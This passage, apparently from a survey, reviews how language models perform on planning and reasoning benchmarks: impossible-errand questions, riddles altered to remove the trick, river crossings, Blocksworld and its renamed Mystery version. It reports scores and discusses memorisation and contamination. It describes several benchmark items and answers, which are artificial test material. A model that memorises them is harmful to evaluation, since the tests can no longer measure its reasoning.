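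The models still did worst on conditions like the one in the car wash question, where something had to be at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. On average, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, went further and wrote questions in which the whole errand is impossible. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel that is open at the bottom. The question gives walking speeds, prices and a deadline, but the correct answer is that the sand will fall out. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of 1,145 such questions. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 only 8.8%.

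These scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They rewrote the questions until strong models failed them, and four of those models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then took the test. They also report no human baseline. Models often identified the problem but complied with the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of its answers. The researchers took such answers from four models and asked each model directly whether the impossible step was possible. The models answered correctly at least 90% of the time, so they mostly had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it.

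Neither of these two studies tested models released after July 2026, so the results don't show how newer models would do. The original car wash question can no longer settle this, because it is now famous and a new model may have learned the answer, so the gift card version may now be a better test.

### Instructions that change the answer

Since the models often have the knowledge they need, a better prompt might help them use it. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car wash question with the distance set at 100 metres. With no instructions, the model recommended driving in none of 20 attempts. When told to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. All 17 answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three failures described it as getting the person there. Adding details about the user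 and some background raised the number of successes to 20.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the same instruction to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 attempts. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the instruction, so the model may have needed less help than its predecessor.

The instruction worked much less well inside the 60-line prompt of a job-interview coaching product. There, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0 of 20 right with one user's profile and 6 of 20 with another's. Jo blames other lines in the prompt that encouraged the model to put its answer first. In one test, the model first recommended walking, then went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. That fits Jo's explanation, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways.

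Jo's results also cover only the version of the question where driving is right, so an instruction that made the model recommend driving for everything would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues tested three general instructions on four models using their paired scenarios, and only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first did not help it notice real conditions, but made it apply absent ones about 5 percentage points more often.

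Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check first whether the task was physically possible raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The same doubt applies here, because every task in their test was impossible. The gain could come partly from the models calling more tasks impossible, whether or not they were. That tendency may also explain some of Claude 2's success with impossible problems in the 2023 test of improvised tools.

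### Riddles without the trick

In a Princeton University study, *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same test. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

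Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The researchers brought 100 people to the campus, where each answered three riddles and three altered ones on paper with no time limit. Any logically valid answer counts as correct in the percentages below. The last column gives the results of a memorisation test, in which each model received the first 40% of a riddle and had to continue it word for word.

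| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The models did much worse when the riddles were altered to remove the trick, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions came from looking for one. Memory of the original riddles seems to have been part of the cause. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high.

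Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial exception. It scored only 10 points lower on the altered riddles and still did better than people, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had memorised as many of the riddles, lost 63 points. So a model can memorise a riddle and still avoid giving the remembered answer when a detail changes.

People showed the opposite pattern, but the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew a riddle, so the results don't show whether people cope better with changes to familiar riddles. These participants found the original riddles hard and the altered ones easy, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the models' poor results on the altered riddles. When a model gives the famous answer, it may sometimes be responding to what the user probably meant, since a user who sends a slightly wrong version of a famous riddle has usually misremembered it.

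Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used extended reasoning. They also asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to work through the problem. The results therefore don't show how the same models would do if they could reason at length. The Gemini models may have reasoned before answering anyway, because Google's Pro models normally do and the researchers changed the default reasoning setting only for Qwen. That might help explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still got only 47.0% of the altered riddles right.

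*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, solved 29.5%. GPT-4o solved three altered puzzles that o3 missed, and o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed. Reasoning probably helped, although the two models differ in other ways too.

Even o3's score left a large gap, but some of the puzzles are questionable. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. In the familiar version, the answer is that the river is frozen. The intended answer to the altered version seems to be that the dog is bald, so the change replaces one trick with another.

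Solving a riddle, like solving a planning problem, starts with working out what the problem requires. A solver who gets this wrong may produce a good plan for a different problem. But most riddles have no actions to put in order, so a solver who does badly on them might still be good at searching for a plan.

### Altered river crossings

River-crossing puzzles test both steps. In the best-known one, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The shortest plan takes 11 crossings. In 1998 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed variations to test whether a program could take account of a new circumstance. In one variation, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. In another, a missionary can walk on water.

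Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, gave models the original and 16 of the variations in 2024. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none of the 17, and GPT-4 solved three. Because all three models failed the original and scored at or near the floor overall, these results are weak evidence about whether the models can adapt to a changed detail.

In the variation where missionaries can't row, all three models produced plans in which a missionary rowed. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it wrote programs to find the plans. Its program solved the original puzzle, but it reused the same approach for variations where it no longer applied. When a missionary could walk on water, it still gave the usual 11 crossings, although seven would have been enough.

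A simpler river-crossing puzzle gives a cleaner comparison. Its standard version takes seven crossings, like the puzzle with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, and all of the models solved it. When Ishay and Lee changed it so that six crossings were enough, only o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved it. Recall would produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single altered puzzle.

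o1-preview also solved the original missionaries puzzle and correctly recognised the three variations that have no solution. But it found plans for only three of the 13 variations that do have one, and wrongly declared five of the others impossible. Its total of seven out of 17 therefore owes a good deal to its readiness to say that no plan exists.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have since solved formal puzzles with much longer plans, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A fair repeat of the test would need new variations, because McCarthy's have been public since 1998 and a newer model could have learned their solutions. It would also need a program to check every crossing.

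## Puzzles whose plans a program can check

A program called a validator can check exactly whether a plan solves a formal planning problem, so tests that use validators show more clearly than ratings do how far models have improved and where they still fail.

### From a formal problem to words and back

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam and colleagues generate random Blocksworld problems in PDDL. Templates turn each formal fact into a phrase, such as "the red block is clear", and join the phrases together. The prompt lists the four actions and every restriction on them, gives one solved example, and poses the new problem. The model has to write one action per line. A parser matches each line to a template, or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as the objects. It then passes the result to a validator called VAL. If the parser can't find a plan in the answer, the answer counts as wrong.

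Human raters are more forgiving than a program. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, complain that people often give the benefit of the doubt to a plausible plan that nobody could carry out. They split planning into finding out which actions are available and putting those actions in an order where none spoils another. Models learn a lot about available actions from text. A wedding plan requires much of that knowledge but little careful ordering, so a model can write an impressive one even if it orders actions poorly. A Blocksworld prompt supplies all the actions and tests only the ordering.

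This precision has drawbacks. A validator could have scored the plan to build a bookshelf from cinder blocks only if its rules had included cinder blocks from the start, but the achievement was thinking of them. A validator also gives no credit for a near miss, and a badly formatted answer can look like a failure to plan. High scores on checked puzzles and high ratings for everyday plans are therefore evidence of different abilities, and a model can have one without the other.

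### Blocksworld in 2022 and 2023

The first version of *PlanBench* came out in 2022, and the researchers added GPT-4 the next year. The table shows how often each solver found a valid plan after being shown one solved example.

| Solver | Valid plans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 of 600 | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 of 600 | 6.2% |
| Instruct-GPT3 | 41 of 600 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 206 of 600 | 34.3% |
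| People | 39 of 50 | 78.0% |

These problems were easy for a classical planner, which found a shortest plan in 0.149 seconds on average. GPT-3 and Instruct-GPT3 solved none of the problems with five blocks.

To find out what was wrong with GPT-4's plans, Valmeekam and colleagues scored them again under more lenient rules. Every action could go ahead even if its conditions weren't met, and no action could undo anything. About 39% of the plans still missed the goal because they left out an action needed to achieve some part of it. Many of GPT-4's failures were therefore more serious than slips such as picking up a block that had another on top.

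GPT-4 was also bad at predicting the result of a plan, and a solver that can't do this is unlikely to plan reliably. Given a starting arrangement of blocks and a list of actions that could all be carried out, it predicted the final arrangement correctly in only 191 of 600 cases.

*PlanBench* also tests robustness directly. The solved example and the new problem have the same start and essentially the same goal, described differently, so the model only has to repeat the plan it has just read. GPT-4 did this in 76.8% of cases when the parts of the goal came in a different order, but in only 58.0% when the example described the goal partially and the new problem described it in full. Since copying the plan was enough, these failures are good evidence that GPT-4's answers depended on wording. It also found valid plans for fewer Blocksworld problems when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the problems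 in PDDL (75 of 600) instead of English (206 of 600).

The human baseline comes from 50 people who each tried one problem drawn at random from the collection. They read the same rules the models were given and practised on an example. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the procedure more fully in an earlier version of the paper. Each person wrote a plan freely, then rebuilt it by choosing actions from a list, and received a bonus if the plan was valid. Of the 50 people, 39 succeeded, and 35 of those found a shortest plan, although nobody had asked them to. In a separate group of 23 people working without help, 17 succeeded.

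Only 50 people took part, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but even the low end is far above GPT-4's score. The comparison shows that people were better than GPT-4 at small block puzzles in 2023, but not that they were more robust, because they saw only one version of the puzzle.

Reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 onwards have done much better on these problems. On *PlanBench*'s logistics problems, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, GPT-4 solved 14% in 2023. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.8% for Gemini 3 Flash but only 49.3% for GPT-5.4. These two scores are less reliable than GPT-4's because another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers by comparing them with reference plans. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the logistics score varied by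 10 points, whereas a validator would have given the same verdicts each time. But judging errors of that size can't explain the rise from 14% to nearly 97%.

### Longer puzzles and the dispute over a reasoning limit

Exact checking also lets researchers enlarge a puzzle step by step until a model fails. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) did this with four puzzles, including Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

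The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. On middle-sized ones, the reasoning versions did clearly better. On the largest, both scored zero. The reasoning models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, though they had room for more. The paper concludes that reasoning models fail at larger sizes than ordinary ones but have the same basic limits.

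Critics replied within weeks. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to Claude Opus, that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river crossing, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Under this rule, a boat that holds three can take five pairs across, but not six or more. No model could solve those larger crossings, so the results for them don't measure planning ability.

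The models' failures on the smaller crossings are still evidence against them. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) defended reasoning models but found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working only in text, couldn't get five pairs across in a boat that holds three and sometimes declared solvable crossings impossible.

Khan and colleagues also argue that the models ran out of tokens on the Tower of Hanoi. They estimate that each move takes about 8 tokens to write, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would need about 65,500 tokens, just over the models' limit of 64,000. They add that small errors build up over a long solution. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of getting all m moves right is pᵐ. The table applies both arguments to several puzzle sizes, and the last column adds a less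 accurate solver than the one in their example.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the moves | Success if 99.99% of moves are right | Success if 99.5% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 248 | 99.7% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,016 | 98.7% | 53% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 44% | almost 0% |

The space limit is a good explanation for failures at 13 disks, but not for failures at far fewer. Khan and colleagues say the models failed at around 13, but La Malfa and colleagues say earlier papers found that models couldn't manage more than six. Writing out the moves for seven disks takes only about a thousand tokens, which leaves plenty of room for working. Lawsen suggests that models have some awareness of their limits and so might stop before reaching them, but this is hard to believe when seven disks take only 127 moves.

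The argument from accumulated errors is more convincing. The solver in the last column would seem to fail suddenly between seven and ten disks, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. A score of zero on large puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model's reasoning has reached a new limit. However, the formula doesn't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, and a solver that caught its own mistakes would succeed more often than pᵐ.

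Another Apple result fits this explanation. Models given a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Their main difficulty was apparently carrying out a long procedure without a mistake. That is a weakness in a planner, but we learn little from it about how models handle unfamiliar problems, since the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computing.

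Letting a model write and run programs removes much of this difficulty. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved a crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method failed in its own simulation, so it tried another, which worked. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also wrote a program for the 20 pairs, but the plan broke the rules and GPT-4o didn't notice. Khan and colleagues take this as proof that the original failures came from a lack of tools. The result shows that o4-mini could find a general method, at least in this one demonstration, but a program then worked out the individual moves, so the tests with and without tools measure different things.

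Without tools, newer models have solved problems well beyond the sizes in dispute. GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems in a range tested by La Malfa and colleagues, and the 2026 comparison with prizewinning planners included plans of more than a thousand steps. But length alone can still make a problem hard. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, GPT-5 solved only 34% of problems set in corridors 90 to 100 squares long, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 76%.

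### One extra sentence

Adding a rule can make a puzzle less familiar without making it much longer. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 one-sentence additions for Blocksworld and 100 for a game about finding a coin in a house, and attached each to a suitable problem. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to reverse the stack. The added sentence requires the solver to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. A valid plan puts the red block on the table, picks up the yellow block and puts it back down, then stacks the blue block on the red one.

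Adding such a sentence often halved the share of valid plans. Huang and colleagues describe this as a result about four reasoning models, but they also tested ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost around 30%. On problems with 50 blocks, every other model did much worse even without an added sentence, and adding one then cut the scores of the better DeepSeek models by more than half.

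These results suggest that a good score on standard Blocksworld overstates how well a model can plan under rules it hasn't seen in that puzzle before. They are weaker evidence about robustness, because many of the additions also make the problem harder. The yellow block, for example, adds two actions and something to remember. Huang and colleagues did not test people, who might also have forgotten the yellow block.

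Some additions are also confusing. One published example describes a red block on top of a blue one and then adds that all the blocks are on the table. The added sentence is meant to replace the original description, but a solver could reasonably think that the problem contradicts itself. Another example states a new goal that conflicts with the old one. Models that stuck to the original description may have misread the experimenter's intention rather than failed to find a plan. The rule about the yellow block has no such ambiguity, so separate results for rules of that kind would be the most informative. Huang and colleagues did break the scores down by type of addition, but found no decisive pattern.

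### Acting one step at a time

Most of these tests require a whole plan at once. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had models carry out their plans step by step. They wrote 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution, in five settings, including Blocksworld, matching hospital patients with suitable beds, and spreading network traffic across servers. GPT-5 turned the hidden PDDL into ordinary prose, which the researchers checked by hand.

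The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They chose models without training for long reasoning because the prompting methods being tested were designed for such models. The study dates from October 2026, but the models are from a much older generation.

When models had to write out the whole plan, GPT-4o did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%) with a prompt to think step by step. When models had to act instead, they could look up the task, the rules and the current situation through separate queries, and an impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o again did best, solving 16 of the 40.

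Acting one step at a time should have been no harder than writing a complete plan, because a model could have used four queries to collect everything in the written task, worked out a full plan, and carried it out within the permitted number of steps. The models rarely did this. They checked the current situation before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. But failing to check can't be the whole explanation, since a model writing a complete plan can't check anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the models committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, which seems likely. Having a second copy of the model review each action didn't help, perhaps because the reviewer saw only what the first copy had seen.

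The models were even worse at recognising tasks with no solution. They did so in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those successes came from a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, whereas o1-preview had tended to make that mistake on McCarthy's river crossings.

### Answering with and without written working

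*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, October 2026) gives a much better picture of newer models. It has 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, of which 256 are impossible. In one problem, a student has to print her exam admission card, which takes 10 minutes, at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then travel for 25 minutes. She can get there in time if the gate closes at 8:45, but not in the impossible version, where it closes at 8:30.

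| Model | Right plan when one exists | Impossible requests recognised | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.4% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82.7% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with written working | 76.9% | 90.2% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, answering directly | 19.5% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answering directly | 12.8% | 39.5% | 19.6% |
| Calling every request impossible | 0% | 100% | 25.6% |

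The two rows for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, are the most useful comparison because they show the same trained model with its written working switched on and off. It found nearly four times as many right plans with the working on. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, because any similar problems in the training data were equally available in both modes. The model seems to need the working to build plans that it can't produce in one go.

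When the model could not write out its working, it also called 41.0% of the solvable problems impossible, compared with 2.0% when it could. Much of its 64.1% score for recognising impossible requests therefore comes from a general tendency to call problems impossible.

The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the models that answered directly is much weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning. The direct-answer models were all open models with at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the test didn't include GPT-6.1 Sol with its reasoning switched off. Its lead could come from its size and training as well as from its reasoning.

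Written working didn't always help this much. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4 an example that tracked the blocks after every action and asked it to do the same, but it solved 214 of 600 Blocksworld problems, up from only 206. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped more in tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, raising its score from 23 of 40 tasks to 31, although they made enough comparisons that this gain could be due to chance. Letting a model write out its working is evidently not enough by itself. The much larger gain for Qwen3.5-27B suggests that a model also has to learn how to use written working, but the three models and their tasks differ too much to be sure.

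*BANGLAPLAN* compares each plan with a single official answer instead of using a validator. It gives rules for choosing between equally good plans, and any plan other than the official one is marked wrong. This strictness hardly matters for weak models. Masud and colleagues checked 50 wrong plans by the smallest Qwen model, and 49 broke a firm requirement of the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote only six wrong plans in the test, and three of them met every requirement but chose the wrong one of several equally good options. The model would have scored slightly higher with a validator that accepted any workable plan.

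Models planned about as well in Bangla as in English. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% on the Bangla problems and 97.4% on their English translations, though English is far more common on the web. Qwen3.5-4B scored higher overall in English, but mainly because it called more requests impossible. Its share of correct plans was nearly the same in both languages, at 8.3% in Bangla and 8.6% in English.

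## The same puzzles with the words replaced

Renaming the words in a puzzle removes their meanings and leaves only the rules, whereas translating it from Bangla into English keeps the meanings. Drew McDermott introduced renamed puzzles at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing a particular puzzle. Valmeekam and colleagues later used them to test whether language models plan from the rules or rely on what the words mean.

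### Why new names should make no difference

A renaming f gives every old name one new name, and never gives two old names the same one. Let γ(s, a) again be the situation that follows when someone carries out action a in situation s, and let γ′ be the same function for the renamed puzzle. Then

γ′(f(s), f(a)) = f(γ(s, a))

Taking a renamed action in a renamed situation gives the renamed version of the original result. Because this holds at every step, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is a valid plan for the original problem exactly when the renamed plan, f(a₁), f(a₂), …, f(aₙ), is valid for the renamed problem. Both problems therefore have the same number of valid plans, with the same lengths. If nothing else about the test changes, a reliable drop in a model's score must come from the change of words.

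In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that a model that reasons should still solve a problem after its terms are renamed, so a model whose score collapses was probably matching patterns. That suspicion is reasonable, but a drop in score alone doesn't prove it. Familiar names may help a solver recall stored plans, but they also make the problem easier to reason about, since anyone who reads "holding" and "hand empty" knows at once that they can't both be true. New names can also suggest something false or be hard to tell apart. Even a solver that reasons well might make more mistakes while keeping track of a dozen 16-character strings.

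### The three-block problem in disguise

The best-known renamed puzzle is Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues made by giving Blocksworld's actions and relations unrelated English names. A block with nothing on it has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and a block in the hand has "pain". An empty hand is "harmony", and a block "craves" the block it sits on.

The three-block problem from the start of this account had C on A, with A and B on the table. In the Mystery Blocksworld version, object c craves object a, objects a and b have planet, objects b and c have province, and there is harmony. The goal is for object a to crave object b and object b to crave object c. The same six actions solve both versions.

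| Original action | Renamed action | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast object c from object a | Pain c, province a | c craves a, province c, harmony |
| Put C down | Succumb object c | Province c, planet c, harmony | Pain c |
| Pick up B | Attack object b | Pain b | Province b, planet b, harmony |
| Stack B on C | Overcome object b from object c | b craves c, province b, harmony | Pain b, province c |
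| Pick up A | Attack object a | Pain a | Province a, planet a, harmony |
| Stack A on B | Overcome object a from object b | a craves b, province a, harmony | Pain a, province b |

A reader can check this plan without thinking of blocks. For instance, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and object a has no province until someone feasts object c from it. Finding the plan is much harder without picturing a hand and a table.

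The English versions of the two puzzles differ in more than their names. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, such as that a block can be picked up only if the hand is empty, while the Mystery prompt lists the facts that must be true before each action and the facts it changes. This could explain some of the difference in scores, but it can't be the main cause. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 both puzzles in PDDL, it solved 106 of 600 problems with the original names and 3 with the Mystery names.

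### From GPT-4 to o1

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems when they were given in English without a solved example. It solved one with the Mystery names and none with random strings. With a solved example, it solved 26 with the Mystery names and 12 with random strings. Tracking the blocks after every action, which had barely helped on the ordinary puzzle, raised the Mystery score to 54, or 9%.

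A year later, little had changed for ordinary models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for ten of them. The best on the plain problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them, but no model reached 5% on the Mystery version with the standard prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had no Mystery score because its safety filter blocked the answers as possibly dangerous. The names "attack" and "pain" may well have triggered the filter.

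The researchers then defined every term in the prompt, such as "attack" for picking a block up from the table and "harmony" for an empty hand. GPT-4 could have translated the problems into ordinary Blocksworld, solved them, and translated the plans back, but it solved only 10%, compared with about 35% of the plain problems. Not knowing what the words meant was therefore only part of its difficulty. It apparently couldn't combine translating and planning, although it could do each to some extent separately.

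OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini about a week before that paper. The results below are for problems posed without a solved example. The o1-mini score on random strings comes from a fuller evaluation, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024).

| Names | Llama 3.1 405B | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery words | 0.8% | 19.1% | 52.8% |
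| Random strings | Not reported | 3.5% | 37.3% |

o1-preview's 52.8% got most of the attention, but o1-mini gives the better evidence about robustness. It did slightly worse than Llama on the ordinary puzzle and much better on the Mystery one, so it fell less on any scale of measurement. Training for reasoning had apparently bought some independence from words, and not only a higher score, though the two models surely differ in other ways.

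o1-preview still lost almost half of its successes. The loss was similar on the logistics puzzle, where it solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random strings. On Blocksworld it also became readier to give up. It never called a solvable plain problem impossible, but it did so for 11.5% of those with random strings.

The researchers added the random strings because the Mystery words had been public since the first version of the test, so o1 might have trained on them. Its lower score on the random strings is consistent with that. But the researchers also rewrote the prompt for the random version to make the rules fully explicit, and long strings may be harder to handle than short words. The 15-point gap between the two renamed versions is therefore a poor measure of contamination.

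### 360 new problems and six newer models

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder version of the test, reported in full in May 2026. They took their eight puzzles from the 2023 planning competition and made a second copy of all 360 problems, replacing the name of every action, relation and object with a random string. The models received the problems in PDDL, along with two solved examples from other puzzles and a short checklist. They had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so they couldn't write a program to do the search. A validator checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

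| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners comes entirely from two puzzles, Childsnack and Spanner, whose plans repeat the same few actions. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 problems in these two puzzles, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six puzzles, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156.

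The small loss under renaming is the more surprising result. Three years earlier, on towers of at most five blocks, GPT-4 had solved 210 problems with the original words and none after renaming. Gemini solved 14 fewer problems after renaming, and luck could account for part of that difference, since it had only one attempt at each problem. On the puzzle about delivering packages, it solved four more problems with random strings than with ordinary names.

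Models that did better on the ordinary problems didn't always have a smaller drop after renaming. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of problems with ordinary names, 157 and 161, but DeepSeek-R1 solved 49 fewer once the names were replaced. GPT-5 was well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary problems but only ten ahead on the renamed ones. Something in Google's training may make its models less dependent on names, but the study can't show what.

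In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method wastes moves, but it solves every problem of this kind, and any valid plan counted. Once a model has worked out the method from the rules, it mostly just has to keep track of the blocks. If only the shortest plan counted, the model would have to search among possible plans, and renaming could have a quite different effect.

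### Puzzles recognised through the disguise

A model can also do well on a renamed puzzle by working out which puzzle it is. Google's models show their working, which let Corrêa and colleagues see that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone and never identified the other four. For example, it might conclude that a grid with things to push around was Sokoban.

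| Puzzle | Identified when renamed | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (taking passengers up and down in a lift) | No | 36 | 35 |
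| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | No | 45 | 44 |

With the words replaced, the model solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognising puzzles had been keeping its score up, it should have lost more on the ones it did not recognise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recall of known puzzles can't fully explain the model's success, and these totals support that conclusion.

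The argument has some gaps. The two groups contain different puzzles, and the unrecognised group includes the two with the most repetitive plans, which may be easier to solve whatever names are used. A model might also draw on a similar puzzle from its training without mentioning it in its working. All eight puzzles were old, so the test doesn't show what Gemini would do with rules that nobody had written down before.

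The scores also don't reflect how much more working Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its token limit. In 2024, o1-preview also took longer on renamed problems, averaging 40 seconds for an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 for a Mystery one and 111 for one with random strings. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how a model's internal representations of renamed actions change as it works, found that the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery problem. These models can partly make up for missing meanings with extra work, so they would probably look more dependent on words if their working were more tightly limited.

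### Replacing the names a few at a time

Most studies replace either all the names or none. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the action and relation names in 40 small Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 without special training for reasoning, solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the problems, respectively.

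The fall from 27 solved problems to 16 is probably real, even with so few problems. The results in between are too uncertain to show whether each replaced name lowers the number solved equally or whether most of the drop comes at one point. The model attempted a plan every time, so the failures came from bad plans rather than refusals. More of its plans contained badly formed actions or actions whose conditions weren't met.

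A second result in the same paper makes the first look less certain. When Debnath and colleagues compared ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld using separately generated problems, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the Mystery ones, which they say they can't explain. Differences between the two sets of problems may have hidden the effect of the names. The stepwise test avoids this by using the same 40 problems throughout, but a much larger test is needed because the model's score on ordinary Blocksworld was 30% on one sample and 67.5% on the other.

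### Names chosen to make a model fail

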